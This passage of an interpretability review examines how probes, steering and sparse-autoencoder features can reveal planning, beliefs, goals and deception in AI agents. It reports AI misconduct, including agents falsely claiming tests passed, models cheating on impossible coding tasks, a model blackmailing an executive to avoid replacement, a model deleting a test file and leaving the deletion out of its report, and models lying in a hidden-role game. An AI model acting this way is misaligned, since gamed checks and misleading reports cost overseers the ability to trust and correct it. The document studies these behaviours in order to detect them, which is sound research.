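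Another set of levels is harder to explain this way. One box and a target are next to each other at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent made this mistake in all 200 levels. The researchers then edited only the entrance square, adding the direction in which the agent would later step into the corridor. With this edit to layer 2, the agent solved many of the levels, which required pushing the first box out of the way. Editing where the agent would walk later changed how it moved the first box, as one would expect if the network checks its moves against a plan.

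The agent could also solve most of these levels without any edits if the researchers first made it stand still for a few moves. During these pauses, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate. In a similar set of levels, the agent solved at least half of those with a two-square corridor without pausing, but needed a three-move pause to solve at least half of those with a fourteen-square corridor. This suggests that its search spreads across the board and needs more time to cover longer distances. The direct evidence that the network evaluates its plans is more limited, consisting mainly of individual examples in which the arrows first trace a blocked route and then switch to an open one.

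### A language model crossing a grid

The Sokoban network's activations are laid out like the board, so labels for squares are a natural choice, but a language model's activations have no such layout. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked it to reach a goal one move at a time on grids drawn in text, from 7×7 to 15×15 cells. They took activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote out its reasoning, and again afterward, just before it gave its move.

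| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of each cell | 75% correct | 60% correct | 20% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.16 moves on average | Off by 2.67 moves on average | – |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct | 25% correct |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

The first probe took the activations and a cell's coordinates as inputs and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open or padding (for cells beyond the edge of a small grid). It located the agent and the goal only roughly, though its best guesses were on average less than two cells away, even on the largest grids. On 11×11 grids, a linear version scored 39.1%, while the non-linear probe scored 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly. However, a linear probe that takes the coordinates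 as extra inputs can only add their contribution to that of the activations. It can't compute whether the cell matches the goal's position, so it would do badly even if the model encoded that position linearly. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

The researchers used the decoded maps to examine the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. This suggests the model often headed for the goal but used a slightly wrong map. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since two of the four moves are often equally good. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (86.9% against 82.5%), so the probe's map is an imperfect copy of whatever map the model uses.

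The plan probe predicted the next ten moves at once, using the moves the model went on to make as labels. Such time-based labels failed for Sokoban but had some success here. Activations from after reasoning were better for predicting the first few moves, while those from before reasoning were better from the fifth move on. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the whole route to the immediate choice.

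Random guessing is a weak baseline for longer sequences. Routes to a goal often continue in a straight line and rarely double back, so a probe that had learned only these patterns would score well above 0.1%. A comparison with a probe given the grid itself, like the baseline in the Sokoban study, would show how much the activations improve predictions of the route.

The interventions give little evidence that the model acts on what these probes read. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal had moved, and copied activations from one to the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Copying all layers at once changed the move, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing everything at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it can't show whether the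 model had a plan.

### The key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues also tested how the same model behaves when a grid contains a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door, which made the key useless, and the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

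The key influenced the model's route even though the key was irrelevant to the assigned task. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions, which explained what keys and doors do, may also have contributed.

None of the probes could have revealed this, because the researchers had trained them on grids without keys, with labels chosen for the assigned task. The map probe had a class for the goal but none for keys, and the distance probe measured only the distance to the goal. On a grid with a key, the map probe would have had to classify the key's cell as "open", "goal" or another of its classes. The plan probe might have predicted the detour, but an auditor would have seen only a poor route and could have attributed it to an inaccurate map.

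Researchers could easily add the missing labels by giving the map probe a "key" class, training a second probe for the distance to the key, and comparing runs where the model takes a detour with runs where it doesn't. But they would know to do this only because they had put the key there. For an agent working on a large software project, the equivalent of the key could be anything that its training associated with success, such as a row of green check marks. A list of labels based on the agent's instructions would probably leave it out.

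### Concepts that span several chess moves

Many chess concepts, such as an attack or an advantage in pieces, apply to a single position. The AlphaZero researchers who taught unnamed concepts to grandmasters also looked for dynamic concepts, which apply to a sequence of positions. They took their labels from the program's own ratings, by comparing the line of play it rated best from a given position with lines it rated lower.

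Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined this idea with an SAE on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Each training example is a pair that shares a starting position s₀. One half adds a later position from the better line and the other a later position from a worse line:

h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(sₜ⁺)]  and  h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(sₜ⁻)]

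Here h(s) stands for the network's activations for position s. The SAE divides its features into a common group, c, and a distinguishing group, d. Besides the usual terms, its training minimises

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists feature by feature. The first term pushes the common features to be the same for both lines. The second penalises any distinguishing feature that is active for both.

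The method requires only a division into better and worse lines, not names for concepts. Poupart found one feature that seemed to track threats by a rook and another that seemed to track the safety of pieces, but chose these examples by hand. As a check, Poupart trained a linear probe to predict from the features which line a position came from. The probe reached an F1 of 0.566 with the features meant to distinguish better lines from worse ones and 0.537 with the common features, where guessing would score about 0.5. The distinguishing features therefore barely separated the lines.

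Even a much higher score would have been weak evidence of planning. The two halves of each pair share a starting position and differ only in the later position. The probe therefore tests whether the network represents the later positions differently when given them as input, and a program that never looked ahead could do that by recognising which position is better. To find a plan, a probe would have to predict the later moves from the starting position alone, as the Sokoban probes did.

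### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

To write a rhyming couplet, a language model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could improvise until it reaches the last word, or choose that word first and write the line to lead up to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the word first. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, describes their experiment and tests whether the result holds in smaller models.

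After the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the ending changed, but only if they made the edit at the line break. Across 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

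The label that revealed this plan was "rabbit", a noun that would appear on most lists of objects. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) notes that such features seem to represent the word whether or not the model is planning to use it. The evidence for a plan came from where the feature was active and what changed when the researchers edited it. An auditor who saw only the label would have concluded that the model was processing something about rabbits.

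A standard auto-label could hide the plan in the same way. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that is active on words that rhyme with "night". It also tends to be active at the line break after a first line that ends in such a word, but not after the second line, where the model has no rhyme left to plan. A description written from the feature's strongest examples would probably mention the words but not the line break. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active in this way at line breaks, and adding a rhyme there doesn't steer that model.

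### When a prediction is not a plan

Hanna and Ameisen argue that researchers have been too quick to infer planning from predictable future tokens. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict many of its future tokens, but the model needs no plan to produce them. They count a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write the words that lead up to it (backward planning).

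They tested the difference with short stories. Each model read a story's opening sentence and then wrote a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe used the activations at the prompt's last token to predict which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 in most layers of Llama 3 8B. They then replaced all the activations at that token with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the original animal stayed. The models therefore hardly relied on the activations at that token to choose the animal, even though a probe could predict it from them.

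A plan did show up in a simpler task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must produce "a" or "an" before "accountant". Qwen3 14B usually produced "an" when it was correct, while the two smallest models in the same family always produced "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made the models that had succeeded less likely to produce "an", and strengthening those features helped models that had failed. The label "accountant" met both conditions, though the plan covered only two words.

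For couplets, the results depend on the model. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activations there with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the activations in the best single layer switched the ending to the new rhyme in 63% of samples. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the same replacement had almost no effect. Those two models changed their rhyme only when the researchers edited the last word of the first line, so they probably take the rhyme from that word when they generate the ending.

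An auditor with only the probe would have reached the same conclusion about all three models, although only one of them used the information the probe detected. Even for that one, Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so the model may have represented the sound "-ight" at the line break without having selected "night".

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models for backward planning, in which a model writes a line towards a rhyme it has already chosen. In the larger models, editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The researchers then removed the last word from the second lines written under this edit and had the model complete them, again with the edit in place. If the model had been writing towards the new rhyme, these lines should have led to it more often than the original lines did, but they didn't. The models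 mostly carried the rhyme forward and fitted the ending to it late, although a few features in the larger ones seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

Interventions can mislead too. In four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin added the feature for a rhyme word at the line break. In 703 of 720 samples, the model put that word at the start of the new line and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. The edit strongly affected the output without changing any plan. In a separate test, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break, which should move any plan stored there, whatever its form. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends, not a refutation, which seems right given the models' small size.

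The interventions therefore resolve the objection for only some models. The Sokoban result is the most convincing, because an edit to one label changed a whole sequence of moves in the predicted direction. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku is also good, since the edits changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is still mostly prediction. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size within one family, but size alone doesn't determine which models plan, since Llama 3.1 70B showed no sign of using a rhyme stored at the line break while the smaller Gemma 3 27B did.

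A model may also plan on one occasion and not on the next. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) applied causal criteria to Gemma 2 2B as it wrote short programs. The model switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next. An auditor who finds a plan in one coding session can't assume there is one in another.

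An auditor could apply the Sokoban method to the coding agent by labelling each point in a session by whether the agent will run the tests before its next report to the reviewer. The labels would come from the command logs of past sessions. If a probe could predict these labels early, and if editing the activations changed whether the agent ran the tests, the auditor would have good evidence, before the agent wrote any false report, that it planned to skip the tests. The labels wouldn't show why the agent skipped them.

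## Having a concept and having a belief or a goal

A coding agent may skip the tests because it believes they have already passed, or because its goal is to merge the code and it treats the tests as a delay. Both explanations involve the same concepts, so a list of concepts can't distinguish between them.

Chalmers argues that interpretability must therefore recover propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief, desire or intention directed at a proposition (something that can be true or false). This requires two steps beyond finding concepts. The first is to find out how the concepts combine. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The second is to find out which attitude the system takes to the result. Take the proposition that the reviewer merges the code:

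| The agent's attitude | What it would probably do next |
|---|---|
| Belief that the reviewer has merged it | Move on to the next task |
| Goal that the reviewer merges it | Whatever makes a merge more likely |
| Credence (degree of belief) of 0.3 that the reviewer will merge it | Prepare for a rejection |
| Supposition that the reviewer merges it | Work out what would follow, then drop the idea |

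Chalmers also separates attitudes that are active now, which a network would encode in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would encode in its weights. An agent's readiness to mislead reviewers might leave no trace in its activations until the agent had a reason to do so, and a search of the activations in ordinary sessions would then miss it.

### Keeping a log of attitudes

The long-term aim that Chalmers proposes is "thought logging", a system that lists another system's attitudes as they change. The example is a chess program's log, with a goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, a goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for the lying agent might read:

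- Judgement (0.95): I have not run the tests.
- Goal: The reviewer merges the code.
- Judgement (0.8): If the reviewer believes that the tests passed, the reviewer will merge the code.
- Goal: The reviewer believes that the tests passed.
- Action: I write "All tests passed."

A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests logging only active or important attitudes. An extended log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. In the example, a link from the second and third entries to the fourth would show that the agent wanted the false belief as a means to the merge.

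No existing method produces such a log. Probes come closest for beliefs. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers probed a network trained on the board game Othello for whether a given square held a black or a white tile. When they edited the activations to change the tile's colour, the network's moves changed to match. But training a probe requires known answers, which are easy to get for a board game and much harder for the real world. It is also unclear how to extend probes to goals, since nobody has an independent record of a network's goals. Propositional probes can assemble whole statements from parts, but they too recover only beliefs.

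SAEs can find features that nobody listed in advance, but Chalmers considers them better suited to concepts than to propositions, and sees no clear evidence that they capture goals or credences. One SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, far too few for every possible statement to have its own.

Many models produce written reasoning before they answer. It comes in whole sentences and sometimes includes goals. Its main weakness is that it can be wrong about why the model did something or leave out the beliefs and goals that mattered. An auditor has strong evidence if a coding agent writes that it will claim the tests passed to get its code merged, but learns little if the agent writes nothing of the kind.

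### Topics, traits and attitudes

One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "sycophancy" and is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The feature may mark a trait of the model, as a blush marks embarrassment. It's also possible that the model has the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the published results don't settle this.

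The label therefore has at least three readings, which predict different things:

| Reading | What the feature tracks | Active on a novel about a flatterer? | Active when the model flatters without aiming to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Flattery in the text | Yes | No |
| Trait | The model's own flattering manner | No | Yes |
| Attitude | The model's goal of flattering the user | No | No |

An auditor of the coding agent would face the same ambiguity with a feature labelled "overstatement". The feature might be active whenever the agent reports doing more than it did, even if the agent never represents the difference between its report and its work.

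### Telling a goal from a belief

Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of test for what an internal state represents, which Chalmers calls information and use. Information tests are based on what causes the state, so a state that reliably occurs when cats are around probably represents cats. Use tests are based on the state's effects. For example, on a common account of desire, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true.

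To tell a belief from a goal, an auditor needs to know what changes an internal state as well as how that state affects action. Chalmers describes a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. An auditor who didn't know which internal state was the reading and which was the setting could try editing them. Raising the reading to 70 switches the heating off, but so does lowering the setting to 60, so this experiment can't identify the goal. Opening a window can, because the reading falls and the setting doesn't change.

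Steering experiments on language models have the same weakness if they measure only one action. For a state that involves the proposition "the tests pass", an auditor could look for these differences:

| Change | If the state is a belief | If the state is a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees a test fail | The state weakens | The state persists, and the agent works on the code |
| The agent sees every test pass | The state strengthens | The state stops driving further work |
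| A researcher strengthens the state | The agent stops checking | The agent tries harder to get a pass |

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four standards for calling an internal state a belief. The state should be accurate about things the model could be expected to know, coherent (it shouldn't mark both a statement and its negation as true), uniform across subjects, and used by the model in choosing its output. A state can meet each standard to different degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model partly because the usual way of measuring human beliefs, offering people bets, fails with a system that can't receive a payout.

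The actions of agentic models provide some of the missing behavioural evidence about what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that when a chat model contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement reflects its belief, whereas a coding agent can also take actions that contradict what it says. For example, an agent that reports that its tests passed and then reruns them without saying so probably wasn't sure that they had passed.

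### A test for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by asking whether an agent would still act if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

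The formal version compares the policy π that the agent follows (its rule for choosing actions) with an alternative π̂ that it could have followed. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_Y]

Here U is the agent's utility, a number that measures how well things turn out by its own standards, and E is the expected value. U_Y is the utility when the outcomes in Y are fixed as they would have been under π. Y must also be minimal, meaning that removing any outcome makes the inequality fail. This excludes side effects such as the car. All the expected values come from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

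Suppose the coding agent can either claim that the tests passed or admit that it never ran them. It expects a merge with probability 0.9 after the false claim and 0.2 after the admission. It assigns a value of 10 to a merge and values nothing else.

| What the researcher fixes | Value of the false claim | Value of the admission | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 2 | – |
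| The merge | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| The reviewer's belief that the tests passed | 9 | 9 | Yes, as a means |
| A bug reaching users | 9 | 2 | No |

The third row assumes that the merge depends only on what the reviewer believes. Strictly, the definition applies to each situation separately, and it doesn't count the merge as intended when the reviewer would have merged after either message.

The definition also handles honest mistakes correctly. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own picture of the world. An agent that misread its test output therefore doesn't intend the reviewer to believe something false, because it believes the report is true.

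Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that requires only behaviour. It tests whether the agent acts differently when an outcome is guaranteed. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. An auditor could similarly tell the coding agent that the reviewer will merge the code whatever the report says. If the agent then admits that it skipped the tests, the merge was probably a reason for the false claim. If it still claims that the tests passed, it may be writing the phrase out of habit, or it may have a second reason, such as getting a good rating.

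The behavioural version can go wrong because fixing an outcome also changes what the agent reads. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Similarly, a coding agent might become more honest after reading a sentence about merging "whatever the report says" because the sentence suggests that someone is checking. A control sentence that fixes an irrelevant outcome, such as where the report will be stored, would help rule this out.

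### What the model believes and what someone else believes

Deceiving someone requires keeping track of what they believe. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories to test whether models do this. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about which milk is in the jug, and labelled both whether the statement is true and whether Noor believes it. The two labels agree when Noor sees the swap and disagree when she doesn't, so a probe that detected only truth would be right about Noor's belief half the time.

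Linear probes trained on each attention head in Mistral-7B showed that many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. For most heads, the probes did no better than chance at predicting the character's belief, but for a group in the middle layers they exceeded 80% accuracy. For some heads, a four-way probe could predict both the statement's truth and the character's belief at once.

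The researchers then pushed the activations in various directions and asked the model what the character believed. Each question had two possible answers.

| Model and edit | Correct when the character's belief is true | Correct when it is false | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no edit | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
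| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no edit | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The combined direction clearly helped Mistral. In DeepSeek, it improved accuracy on false beliefs but reduced accuracy on true ones, and the share of stories where the model got both versions right hardly changed. The edit seems to have made DeepSeek favour one kind of answer without making it better at tracking beliefs. Directions found with this task also improved Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs in two related tasks, but in one of them its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%.

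Zhu and colleagues treat the first label as the model's own belief, but that label is based on what is true in the story. The two differ when the model is mistaken, as the coding agent is when it misreads its test output. To test for the model's own beliefs, researchers would need stories that the model misunderstands, with labels based on its misunderstanding.

A lying agent would need to represent that its reviewer believes a false statement, but an honest agent that notices the reviewer's mistake and is about to correct it would represent the same thing. The two agents differ in what they want, which a belief probe doesn't measure.

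### The attitudes nobody has labels for

Most work on attitudes covers belief or knowledge. Chalmers found little on goals, credences or suppositions, and Arghal and colleagues state that there is still no established way to attribute goals to agents reliably. When one of their probes locates the goal square on a grid, it recovers a belief about the map but not a desire to reach the square, since an agent could know where the square is without wanting to get there.

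Guessing a model's goals in advance is also harder than guessing an animal's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that researchers can usually assume an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, but have no comparable list for language models.

Researchers could get labels by keeping the proposition the same and varying the attitude. An agent could read that the tests have passed, be told to make them pass, or have to work out what would follow if they passed. Researchers could then train a probe to separate belief, goal and supposition. The probe might only learn to detect words such as "make" and "if", so they would have to test it on sessions where the agent's situation showed the attitude and no such word appeared.

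### A list of 171 emotion words

The most detailed study of how a list of mental states relates to an agent's behaviour is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). It started from 171 emotion words chosen for diversity. The list includes "happy", "calm", "desperate", "greedy", "stuck" and "docile", but not "curious", "determined" or "disappointed".

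For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion. The stories could not contain the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average over all the emotions:

vᵢ = mᵢ − (m₁ + … + m₁₇₁) / 171

They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues. As with concept activation vectors, each vector depends on the comparison set, so adding a group of words to the list would shift all 171.

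The "desperate" vector mattered in a coding task where the model had to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than Python realistically can. The vector became more active as attempts failed, and was active when the model chose a shortcut that worked only for evenly spaced numbers. To test whether the vector affected this choice, the researchers added or subtracted it at 5% of the activations' typical size. They did the same in a scenario where the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive who is about to replace it is having an affair.

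| Behaviour | No edit | More "desperate" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" | Less "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the adding task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Blackmailing the executive | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

The blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model, because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Across seven impossible coding tasks, changing the steering along the "desperate" vector from strongly negative to strongly positive raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In the adding task, the model's text showed no clear sign of desperation when the researchers strengthened the vector, so an auditor who read only the written reasoning would have missed a state that changed what the agent did.

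These results show that the vector marks more than a topic. They don't show that it is an attitude such as a belief or a goal, because it doesn't specify what is believed or wanted. The model seems desperate to pass the tests in the coding task and to avoid replacement in the blackmail scenario, but the same vector is active in both. An auditor who saw its activation rise would know that the agent was under some kind of pressure but not what it wanted.

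The vector also doesn't show whose emotion it represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker and another for the other speaker, but none specific to the AI assistant. The same directions applied to users and fictional characters. The researchers also didn't find a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to distinguish 15 emotions in dialogues where characters hid or didn't express what they felt, and its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

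The word "desperate" may be an approximate label. Stories about desperate characters also tend to involve urgency, high stakes and a lack of options, and the vector could represent any of these. Repeating the experiment with vectors for "determined" and "urgent" would show whether desperation predicts cheating better than these related concepts do. The label "blackmail" was also too narrow. With strong steering towards "angry" or away from "calm", the model sometimes exposed the affair to the whole company, which didn't count as blackmail.

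Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) treats their study as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. The effect on cheating matters to an auditor whether or not the model has emotions.

### Do models have attitudes at all?

Some philosophers and computer scientists object that a language model can't believe or want anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track truth because that helps it predict text. Whether it does is an open question for experiments, and they accept that the answer could be no.

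A different objection is that beliefs require a mind or consciousness. Chalmers avoids this objection by widening the term to "generalized propositional attitudes", which even a thermostat can have. This lets the research go ahead, but the standard is very low. An auditor learns little from knowing that an agent has goals in the sense that a thermostat does, until experiments show which goals it has and how they respond to new circumstances.

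*AI Wellbeing* (2025) defends the stronger conclusion that, on many accounts of belief and desire, language agents can really have both. It argues partly that these agents store their beliefs and plans as English sentences, which play the role that beliefs and desires play in everyday explanations of behaviour. It concedes that an account based on the details of human psychology might exclude them. The argument from stored sentences covers only beliefs and desires that the agent has written down, which an auditor can read without any interpretability method.

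The most relevant objection for concept vocabularies is that belief and desire are the wrong categories. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that these are crude terms from folk psychology, the everyday theory people use to explain each other. Chalmers agrees that researchers may have to refine or replace them, but expects any useful explanation of an AI system to include something like goals and models of the world. A full account of the computation might predict every action, but it would be too complex for people to follow and wouldn't give the reasons for what the system did.

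That reply is convincing for an agent that adjusts its reports to get a merge, since its behaviour changes when the merge no longer depends on the reports. It is less convincing for an agent that writes "tests pass" out of habit, because that agent may have no belief about the tests and no purpose in mentioning them.

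## Why the label "deception" can miss deception

An agent that writes "tests pass" out of habit may mislead its reviewer without strategically deceiving anyone. Strategic deception requires a particular combination of beliefs and goals, and a method that responds to only some of those beliefs and goals will fail to distinguish deception from other behaviour.

### The parts of a deception

A strategic deception has a speaker, a target, a content that the speaker wants the target to believe but does not believe itself, and a purpose that the target's false belief would serve. When the coding agent lies, these are the agent, the reviewer, the claim that the tests passed, and the merge. Similar cases lack one of the parts or assign it to someone else:

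| Case | Speaker | Target | Does the speaker disbelieve the content? | Does the false belief serve a purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lies to get its code merged | The agent | The reviewer | Yes | Yes |
| The agent misreads its test output | The agent | The reviewer | No | No |
| The agent skips the tests and writes "tests pass" from habit | The agent | The reviewer | Perhaps | No |
| The agent writes a story about a lying programmer | A character | Another character | Yes | Yes, for the character |
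| The agent summarises a news report about fraud | The fraudster | The victims | Yes | Yes, for the fraudster |

As a topic label, "deception" fits both the story and the news report because each contains every part of a deception, but the model isn't the one deceiving in either case.

A model can also deceive without writing a false sentence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a session in which the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five targets passed and didn't mention the deletion. The report may have been true word for word, but a reader would assume that the model had left the test files alone.

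### Text about lying and text that lies

An SAE feature would get the label "deception" mostly from passages about deceit, such as reports of fraud or stories of betrayal. A lying model has good reason to avoid such language. When Claude Opus 4 lied about its role in a game, it began by promising to answer "directly and honestly", so the wording of the lie resembles a passage about honesty.

Like the "sycophancy" feature, a "deception" feature might therefore track only the topic and be inactive when the model lies. Another feature might be active whenever the model lies but have a different label because its strongest examples rarely mention lying. An auditor who searched the labels for "deception" would find only the first feature.

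The same feature could also both represent the concept of lying and help the model lie. A model might use that concept to plan a lie, much as a person can think "I'll have to lie about this". Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built a test from a party game in which players hide which side they are on. The model reads an invented record of five rounds, then gives a speech in the sixth. Its secret role is leader of the Fascists, and it wins if the other players elect it president. Two players ask it directly which party it belongs to. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. Because the prompt states the model's role, a false answer is unlikely to be an honest mistake.

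All 38 models lied at least once, but even a model that lies in only 20% of games has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten. Grok 3 lied in two games out of ten. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and the researchers lost some of their records when a hosting service closed. The prompt also included an instruction to play ruthlessly to win so, as the researchers acknowledge, the result can't show that models lie without such an instruction.

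They then examined Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for that model family. They chose features by searching the auto-labels for words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood". The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the deceptive examples. A feature labelled as secrecy in interactions did activate reliably.

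DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that auto-labelled features fail to capture strategic dishonesty. Their evidence is suggestive but limited, because they give no activation rates and no comparison with honest speeches. The game is about secret loyalties, so the secrecy feature might be just as active when a player tells the truth. An appendix also lists two of the inactive features as "consistently flagged", which seems to contradict the main text unless the phrase refers to the search for labels. Some of the other lies they tested came from published transcripts of GPT-4 acting as a stock trader. Gemma was only reading those lies, so its features could not show what happens inside a model that is lying.

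### Turning the deception features down

The steering experiments used Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. The researchers renamed the parties Snails and Slugs to avoid political associations. If the features labelled "deception" produce the lie, suppressing them should make the model admit that it is a Slug. The researchers tried more than 100 hand-picked features, including ones for lying, scheming and identity. The model still lied when any single deception feature was suppressed as far as possible. When they did the same with a feature for bananas, the model stopped mentioning bananas.

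There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. Strengthening a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Strengthening one labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. That label describes the target's false belief, a part of deception that a label such as "falsehoods" leaves out. This is only one observation, but it is worth testing on a larger scale.

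The other features could have failed for several reasons. The model may not need a concept of deception to produce this lie, because "I am a Snail" is the answer that wins. The lie may also depend on many features together. The researchers suggest that lying could be so closely tied to playing the game that any edit strong enough to stop the lying also ruins the model's play.

They got a more encouraging result when they chose features by their activations instead of their labels. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts in which it acts as a stock trader with an inside tip, and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found the trade without making it, or refused. They then ranked features by how much their average activation differed between trades and refusals. Plots of the features showed a clear separation between trades and refusals. The same happened with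 an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model.

This comparison doesn't test for deception. Trading on an inside tip is illegal, but the trader lies only if they later hide the tip. A response that places an order also looks very different from a refusal. The features from the smaller SAE did have labels, and four of the most discriminating were "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". We would expect these features if the method had only learned to recognise a trade.

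### Features that were active during a cover-up

The best evidence that labelled features can detect deception comes from the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic found a few rare cases in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid the violation, and examined two of them closely.

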